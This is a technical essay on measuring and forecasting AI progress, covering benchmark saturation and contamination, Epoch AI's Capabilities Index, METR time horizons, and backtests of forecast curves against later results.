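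Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had previously put the error rate at 5–10%. Near the top of the scale, the choice between this estimate and OpenAI's makes a large difference. If 7.5% of tasks are faulty, a model with a raw score of 80.9% solved 87% of the sound ones, or 1.9 logits. With OpenAI's figure, it solved 97%, or 3.4 logits. In the example above, that gap would equal a year and a half of progress.

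Even the corrected figure holds only if models fail every faulty task, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

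Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI did not measure how many points contamination had added to each score, so this comparison does not prove that memorization caused the rise. There is also no simple way to correct the scores, because faulty tasks lower them and contamination raises them, by amounts that differ between models. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

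Changes in how evaluators run a test can also look like progress. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its test environments, token limits and scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results. The same models then scored significantly higher. Epoch AI re-ran key models and now shows only the new results by default. Joining the old and new series would produce a jump caused by the upgrade rather than by better models.

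### Which tests are in use

Researchers tend to replace a test with a harder one once the best models approach its maximum score, so the tests in use are often in the steep middle of their curves. In the example, someone who followed only tests with scores between 27% and 73% would always see gains of 23 points a year, three times the last gain on the sound test. Averaging over every test ever made understates progress, because a growing share of the tests can no longer register any.

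New tests also start from unusually low scores because their makers want questions that current models get wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each candidate question correctly, and the test's maker tries each question on it once and keeps only the ones it gets wrong. Based on those first attempts, the model scores 0% on the finished test. On a second attempt it scores about 50%, without having improved. Trying each question several times before choosing reduces this effect, but forecasters should still be wary of a trend that begins with the models used to select the questions.

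### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single test can follow progress only while scores stay well away from both ends. Item response theory joins many tests into one longer scale. It comes from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Anson Ho and four colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind applied the idea to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using this equation:

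score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

This is the ECI's equation with labels added for model m and benchmark b. A model scores 50% when its capability C_m equals the difficulty D_b. If a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, its slope α_b is shallow, because models solve a few more tasks with each increase in capability.

This example joins two tests, both with a slope of 1. An older model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Its capability is therefore 2 logits above the easy test's difficulty and 1 logit below the hard test's, so the tests differ in difficulty by 3 logits. A newer model has taken only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts it 1 logit above that test's difficulty and 2 logits above the older model. It would score about 98% on the easy test, where the 2-logit advance would appear as a gain of only 10 points.

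The method needs models with scores on several of the same benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer scores. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. The equation alone doesn't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

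The resulting scale predicts METR's time horizon better than the typical single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Because this check held out models rather than later dates, testing forecasts over time still requires hindcasts of the index itself.

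Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%:

score(m, b) = α_b·(C_m − D_b), cut off at 0 and 1

The logistic and the clipped line fit almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, and both typically missed by about 10 percentage points. This near-tie is a problem for extrapolation because the two curves can imply different rates of progress. If three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one test, the two gains are equal on the logistic, but on the clipped line the second is only about two thirds of the first. The disagreement should shrink where many tests of different difficulty overlap, because a model near the top of one test is in the middle of another. It is likely to be largest for the newest models, because few tests are hard enough for them.

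### How the ECI treats saturated tests

Epoch AI has since changed how it estimates the constants for its Capabilities Index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new version gives each model a range of plausible capabilities instead of a single best value. The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

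Epoch AI assumes that the noise in a score is largest in the middle of the range and shrinks towards both ends:

standard deviation of the score = 2·s_b·√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s_b is the noise at an expected score of 50%. But the score's response to a gain in capability, α_b·μ(1 − μ), shrinks even faster. Dividing the noise by the response gives the approximate uncertainty that one score leaves about capability:

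uncertainty in C ≈ 2·s_b / (α_b·√(μ(1 − μ)))

If ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, has noise of 10 percentage points for scores near 50%, a model's ECI is uncertain by about 1.9 points at that level. The uncertainty rises to 4.4 points at a score of 95% and 9.6 points at 99%. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 9.6 points is more than half a year of progress. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%.

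Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that the index has no maximum, and Epoch AI found that it rose in a straight line, without the slowdown seen on SWE-bench Verified. But keeping the index precise requires a steady supply of tests that the best models have not yet mastered. New tests only partly solve this problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because nearly all the available scores were on the flat bottom of the curve. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would overestimate how long models will take to master the tests.

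### What a common scale cannot fix

A single score cannot show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The choice of benchmarks also affects how much weight each kind of task gets. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. The trend seems fairly robust to this choice. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, and when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median yearly rise was 0.54 and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

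Developers may also train their models with particular tests in mind. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores with ten on which they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. This is mildly reassuring about the index as a whole, but with so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. It also can't detect training that inflates scores on both groups equally.

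A deeper objection is that benchmarks may show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Stretching one part of the capability scale and squeezing another would preserve every ranking but could turn a straight trend into an accelerating one.

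The item response model deals with this by assuming a particular curve between capability and score, and its near-tie with the clipped line shows that the data do little to justify that choice. An index that rises in a straight line can still predict next year's benchmark scores, so forecasts can be useful despite Lewis's objection. But the objection weakens any claim that a straight line on the index means constant progress in ability itself.

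### When a suite runs out of long tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to estimate it are limited in length. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* shows that METR did not believe the upper figure, but it had too few long tasks to rule it out. Then, in January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31.

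The larger suite narrowed such intervals only briefly. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the suite as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than 8 hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

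The interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. Its upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that a model's time horizon depends most on the tasks it solves about half the time. Successes on shorter tasks rule out a much lower time horizon, but only failures on longer tasks can rule out a much higher one, and the suite has few long tasks. The interval spans a factor of 12, or about two years of growth at METR's original doubling time of 207 days, so an exponential and a curve that was starting to flatten could both pass through it.

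With so few long tasks, results on very easy ones can also change the estimate. Suppose a model solves 70% of four-hour tasks and 99.8% of one-minute tasks. A logistic curve through those two points gives a time horizon of 9.5 hours. If careless mistakes reduce its success on one-minute tasks to 98%, the curve becomes shallower and the measured time horizon nearly doubles to 18 hours, even though the model has become worse.

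Real estimates are less fragile than this because they use many tasks, but they have the same problem. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, though it makes little difference for most models. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite.

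The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all human times are too long by the same factor, the trend line shifts but keeps its slope, whereas an error that grows with task length would change the slope. One plausible source of such an error, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people.

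Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. METR nevertheless added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

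### Does twice as long mean equally harder?

Longer tasks help only if human time remains a good guide to difficulty. METR's standard method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line assumption with a flexible curve f that converts human time into difficulty:

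ln( P / (1 − P) ) = A − β·f(log₂ t)

P is the chance of success, A is the AI model's ability, t is the human time for the task, and β is a constant shared by all the models. The curve f could take any smooth shape that never falls as tasks get longer. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less extra ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

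Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and both beat a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave nearly the same results, so the flat stretch barely changes recent estimates.

It also distorts the trend surprisingly little. On a logarithmic scale, METR's published time horizons almost exactly match Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores, with an R² of 0.996. METR's exponential trend is therefore close to a straight-line rise in ability measured in logits, like the one in the example at the start of this section. It is less accurate as a literal measure of how long a task the models could handle, especially for models that fell in the flat stretch.

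The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours. The shape of f beyond that length is unknown, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight. Cotra suggests that it might flatten because people can usually divide a month-long software project into shorter pieces, so an AI that reliably handles pieces of a week or two might also manage much larger projects. She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing up the work well is itself a long task. If f did flatten, a small gain in ability would produce a huge jump in time horizon, and the exponential trend would seem to bend sharply upwards. If f became steeper, time horizons would appear to stall even though ability kept rising at the same rate.

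## Backtests on AI benchmark scores and capability indices

If ability rises steadily but scores flatten as they near a test's maximum, it should help to extrapolate ability first and then convert it to a score. Early work predicted scores directly. Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen found that compute predicted the average score over many tasks but not the scores on individual ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that Owen also found forecasting especially hard before scores had reached the steep part of their curve.

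### Six ways to forecast a score

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether estimating ability as an intermediate step improves forecasts. They used 38 open-weight models released between March 2023 and September 2024, all scored on the same six benchmarks, which cover skills such as following instructions, mathematics and graduate-level science.

Each forecast started from either a model's release date or its training compute, x. The one-step methods fitted a logistic curve from x directly to the score:

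score = σ(ax + b)

The two-step methods first fitted a straight line from x to a measure of general ability, z, and then a logistic curve from z to the score:

z = cx + d, then score = σ(ez + f)

They tried two measures of ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The other was the first principal component of the benchmark scores (PC-1), the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. Combining two starting points with three routes to the score gives six methods.

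For the hindcast, they sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to forecast the second, to the first two to forecast the third, and to the first three to forecast the fourth. They scored the forecasts only on frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for compute, no model that used less of it) had beaten. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

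| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method went from date to PC-1 to score, followed by date to Elo to score. Their advantage can't come from the shape of the curve, because substituting the first step into the second gives

score = σ(ec·x + ed + f)

This is the one-step equation with a = ec and b = ed + f. Both methods produce a logistic curve over time and differ only in how they estimate its constants. The one-step method must estimate both constants from the scores of the few frontier models on a single benchmark. The two-step method fits the logistic curve to all the models, including weak ones, and takes the rate of progress from a measure less affected by the quirks of one test.

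Those quirks can be large. On the hardest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 1% in these data, while its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, scored 38%. A grading fault on the leaderboard is a likelier explanation than a collapse in ability. Such errors distort a direct fit to the mathematics scores more than they distort a broad measure of ability, which dilutes them.

A separate test supports this explanation. Pimpale and colleagues gave the logistic step the true value of z for later models, so it only had to convert ability into a score. Across all models, the error was 6.8 points with PC-1, 8.0 with Elo, 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. Release date does worst because developers keep releasing small models alongside large ones. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-72B both came out in September 2024, but they scored 17% and 56% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Date is more useful for forecasting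 the frontier, where it is a proxy for both growing compute and better algorithms.

The ranking of the six methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because each group held only nine or ten models, few of them at the frontier, and some test periods lasted just two months. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points could easily be due to chance. The poor result for compute through Elo shows that a two-step method can produce large errors.

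### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used the date-to-Elo-to-score method to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They chose Elo over the slightly more accurate PC-1 because almost every leading model had an Elo rating. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. The newest model in their data dated from December 2024, so the forecasts extended about a year ahead, several times further than the shortest periods in their backtests.

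They made both a low and a high forecast for two of the tests. The low forecast assumed a simple agent with a few basic tools, and they had run this agent on 17 models themselves. The high forecast also used the best results on public leaderboards, from agents that developers had tuned for the test. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

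| Test and type of agent | Forecast for January 2026 | Reached by the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 74–78% | 20–24 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | at least 55% | on target or too low |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The results for the best agents and for RE-Bench come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven problems. For simple agents on SWE-bench Verified, *AI in 2025* gives 74% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists 77.8% for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent. According to SWE-bench's website, mini-SWE-agent gives a model only a command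 line, so it is even simpler than the agent Pimpale and colleagues used. On Cybench, TakeoverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025, three months before the forecast date, though the set-up may have differed.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach 90%. For the best agents on SWE-bench Verified, they expected this around March 2026, and a leaderboard on the site Inside Job lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. The forecast was very accurate for the score but less certain for programming skill, because OpenAI's audit had put the ceiling for an honest solver at about 84%. For simple agents, they expected 90% in January 2028. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), so the predicted date was at least 16 months too late.

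On Cybench, they expected the best agents to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved all 35 challenges in a subset of the benchmark, according to *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's results. It would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark even if it had failed the other five challenges.

Most of the inaccurate forecasts were therefore too low, a risk Pimpale and colleagues had warned of. Nearly all their data came from models improved mainly through larger pre-training runs, and only two of the 17 models in their agent tests were reasoning models. Their logistic curves for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench already had ceilings of 100%, the highest possible. Lower ceilings would have improved only the one forecast that was too high.

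People did about as well as the curves on two of the tests and much better on the third. Epoch AI's review covers a survey of 421 forecasters, whose median predictions for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Knowing that scores follow an S-curve does not tell a forecaster how quickly they will rise. Some had argued that SWE-bench Verified would saturate quickly because its scores were on the steep part of their S-curve, which was too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this benchmark, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

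### Eight curves on four measures of ability

Pimpale and colleagues assumed that ability rises in a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests that assumption on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the machine-learning test WeirdML. It compares eight curves, where t is the time since the first observation.

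| Curve | Equation for ability |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a break found in the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law in time | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

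The time horizons are already in logarithms, so the single line is METR's exponential trend, and the "exponential" on the list would be an exponential of an exponential.

Epoch AI ran a rolling-origin hindcast on each measure, setting the first cut-off late enough that every curve had at least four or five points to fit. It decided in advance to rank the curves by their error within six months of the cut-off, a compromise between testing forecasts far ahead and having enough data to check them. It also repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only each company's main releases, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

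The reasoning split did best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the WeirdML index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

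Epoch AI tested the rankings by removing single observations or short stretches of data and checking whether another curve took first place. For each measure, several accelerating curves came close to the best one. The test therefore supports acceleration over a single line on three of the four measures, but it does not show what kind of acceleration took place.

### Did the split really predict anything?

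The winning curve benefited from hindsight. The hindcasts began in June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for time horizons, but the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so a forecaster at those early cut-offs could not have drawn a separate line for them. Even at later cut-offs, the forecaster has to know which kind of model will come next, much as the hindcasts of Wright's law used future production figures. This advantage is small from 2025 onwards, when reasoning models were setting all the records.

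The piecewise line could have fit the change even if nobody specified it in advance, but detecting a break requires several points after it. The line's weaker result may reflect only this delay.

The timing of the acceleration also does not fully match the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on the ECI, five months before the first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before the acceleration and about 15 points a year after it. In Epoch AI's listed ECI values, the best score among non-reasoning models rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, but 11 points in the following year. Epoch AI's average of 6 points a year for these models does not show this change. Reasoning may have added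 to a speed-up that had already begun, although GPT-4's score at the start of the series is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

Apparent breaks can also arise by chance. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. A break that appears in several measures is more convincing, but the ECI, time horizons and mathematics scores are based on many of the same models and partly on the same kinds of task.

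None of the eight curves Epoch AI compared has a ceiling, and it constrained the five curved forms so that they could speed up but not slow down. The comparison therefore can't rule out the levelling-off that Ge and colleagues proposed. They had judged that proposal only by its fit to past data.

The ECI values allow a rough test of a saturating curve. Suppose a forecaster had data only up to GPT-5, in August 2025. By then, six reasoning models had set records, starting with o1-mini, as had five earlier models since GPT-4. The table shows what four curves fitted by least squares would have predicted for 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. The saturating curve is L − A·e^(−kt), which approaches a ceiling L.

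| Curve fitted up to August 2025 | Forecast for June 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the six reasoning models | 162.0 | 0.4 too low |
| Saturating curve through the same six | 154.4 | 8.1 too low |
| Line through all eleven models | 158.5 | 4.0 too low |
| Quadratic through all eleven | 177.3 | 14.8 too high |

The saturating curve fitted the six known points better than the line, with a typical error of 0.7 points versus 0.9. But it put the ceiling at 158, which GPT-5.4 Pro passed in March 2026. The line through the reasoning models was within 2.4 points of all seven later records. A forecaster in August 2025 could have used this line, because the difference between reasoning models and others was well known by then.

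This test uses one cut-off and one index, and the index values are later estimates that were not available in August 2025. A line forecast from an earlier start, using only the four reasoning models up to o3, still comes within about 4 points of every later record. The quadratic is far more sensitive to the choice of data. Adding GPT-3.5 in March 2022, at the 113 points that Epoch AI gives for a later version, cuts its error from 15 points to 6. Four months after the cut-off, the quadratic is only about 3 points too high, which helps explain why accelerating curves could score well in a six-month test.

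A straight line on the ECI has therefore held up well for almost a year. By early August 2026, however, no model had scored higher than Claude Fable 5, and the line's prediction had risen to 164. Claude Fable 5 is less than 2 points below that, which is well within the uncertainty of a single score, but a slowdown would also start with a small gap.

### S-curves in compute

A trend over release dates combines the effects of everything that improves over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead asked what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute, and whether that score changes as methods improve. They used thousands of open-weight models, most of them versions that other developers had trained further.

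They estimated a boundary that 98% of models should fall on or below at each level of compute. The highest score would be a poor guide, since one exceptional model can set it. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning test where the next-best version scored 36%. The boundary is a logistic curve in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

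Here y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + L is the ceiling, which is estimated from the data. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so that the curve lies near the top of the scores.

Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next, using the six benchmarks from Pimpale and colleagues' hindcasts. They compared the logistic with a constant, a step function and a flexible rising curve (a spline). The coverage error is the gap between 98% and the share of later models that fell on or below the boundary.

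| Boundary | Coverage error on later models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Constant, ignoring compute | 3.6 |
| Steps | 2.8 |
| Spline | 2.4 |
| Logistic | 2.2 |

These errors are in the share of models that fall below the boundary, not in the benchmark score. If 95.8% of models fall below a boundary meant for 98%, the error is only 2.2 points, but about twice as many models as intended have beaten the boundary. On another measure, which also counts how far scores fall from the boundary, the spline and the logistic were practically equal. The results are better evidence that compute helps predict the best attainable scores than that a logistic is the right shape.

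For four of the six benchmarks, the boundary's coverage stayed within 2 points of the intended level from one period to the next. Too many models scored above the boundary on the hard mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following test. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still fit most benchmarks, but not mathematics, where newer models with the most compute scored well above the curve.

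A separate fit estimates that the attainable mathematics score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the estimated score rose from 15% to 52%. Part of each increase may come from training models of that size on more data, which takes more compute and so would not move the compute boundary.

Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary on later models, but only at levels of compute that both periods covered. Their results support using an S-curve to estimate what later developers can achieve with an amount of compute within the range already observed, for skills that new training methods have not transformed. The results provide little evidence about a model ten times larger than any in the data.

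### How many independent tests are there?

Even thousands of models can provide little independent evidence if many of them share a base model. In the last of Zhang and colleagues' four periods, 197 of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B, so they have the same pre-training compute and many of the same strengths and weaknesses.

Epoch AI's hindcasts overlap heavily too. Between their first cut-offs and April 2026, only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit on the ECI, four on time horizons, three on mathematics and two on WeirdML. That makes at most twelve, all from roughly the same two years of AI development. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts for 53 technologies also overlapped, but technologies such as milk and transistors had far less history in common than two AI benchmarks do.

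Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured how concentrated the sources of AI data are. In a selected sample of 71 quantitative results from 16 sources, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. The squares of the sources' shares add up to 0.542, so the sample is about as varied as one split equally among 1.85 sources (1/0.542).

A change in METR's test could then be mistaken for a change in AI capabilities. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its task suite. A doubling of time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. Epoch AI used the new version, which METR released in January 2026, for hindcasts starting two years earlier, so a forecaster at the time could have measured a slower trend from the same models.

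The lack of separate histories matters most for predicting changes of pace. Farmer and Lafond's error bars reflect trend breaks in several unrelated technologies. The AI hindcasts contain only one clear break, the acceleration of 2024, so they can't show how often breaks occur or whether the next one will be a slowdown.

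## Published forecasts of AI time horizons against later results

Hindsight can enter a hindcast unnoticed, as when Epoch AI drew a separate line for reasoning models at cut-off dates before any such models existed. Forecasts published before the results don't have this problem. METR's time horizons are the best AI series for checking such forecasts, because since 2025 people have published exponential, S-shaped and faster-than-exponential predictions of them. METR's method doesn't favour any of these curves because, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes, it estimates a model's time horizon without using the model's release date.

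### METR's exponential

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line, which has a doubling time of 207 days, to a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. The line reaches that horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval accounts for noise in the tasks, runs and models, and for some choices of method. It excludes possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the larger sources of uncertainty.

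Two earlier checks had given growth rates close to that of the trend since 2019. A trend fitted only to models from 2023 to 2025, without the very short tasks needed to measure older models, rose about 20% faster. Time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but they doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate.

Other results suggested that growth had sped up. The strongest model, o3, was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. If progress followed the trend of 2024 and early 2025, there was a 50% chance that AI would reach one-month tasks in late 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this faster trend because only seven frontier models had come out in that period.

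METR later explained why it had rejected the logistic curve, as well as straight lines and hyperbolas. It had seen no slowdown, and when data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that the real ceiling is far away.

### How the exponential turned out

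In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The table compares this and three earlier measurements with two exponentials. Both start from one hour in March 2025, roughly the best time horizon at that date. One of the earlier measurements, for GPT-5, is a METR figure that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Date | Model | METR's task suite | Measured | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 143 days |
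|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 38 min | 2 h 5 min |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 13 min | 3 h 15 min |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 h | 3 h | 5 h |
| November 2026 | Best public model | November 2026 version | up to 27 h | 7 h | 19 h |

At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would double 2.9 times in the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, growing by a factor of a little over 7. Reaching 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The original exponential was therefore too low by a factor of 3.7, a log error of −1.3. Even the fast end of METR's confidence interval, a doubling every 166 days, gives only about 13 hours.

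The trend from 2024 alone missed by a factor of 1.4, so the estimate METR trusted less gave the better forecast. Adding older data had made forecasts of the costs of older technologies more accurate. That works if the rate of progress stays the same, but AI progress appears to have sped up in 2024, so including five years of slower growth lowers the fitted rate.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon, the 2025 rate gives a horizon of 25 hours by 20 November 2026, while the historical rate gives 11 hours.

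The right window is easier to choose in hindsight than at the time. Before 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

### Three versions of the test

Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, shorter than the 4.2 months calculated above. At that rate, one hour in March 2025 would have become 47 hours by November 2026. The two doubling times don't necessarily conflict, because the 4.2-month figure compares time horizons of one hour and 27 hours that were measured on different sets of tasks. METR had to change its tasks because most of those driving the original estimates took people eight hours or less, as it explained in a progress report (METR, 2026).

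Working back from 27 hours at 3.6 months per doubling gives a time horizon of 4.4 hours for early February 2026, when METR's previous suite put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The new tasks may give shorter time horizons for the same models, the earlier estimate may have been too high, or growth in 2026 may have been slower than one doubling every 3.6 months. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of about eight months, which is slower than METR's original trend. Because the test changed between those two measurements, this doesn't show that growth slowed.

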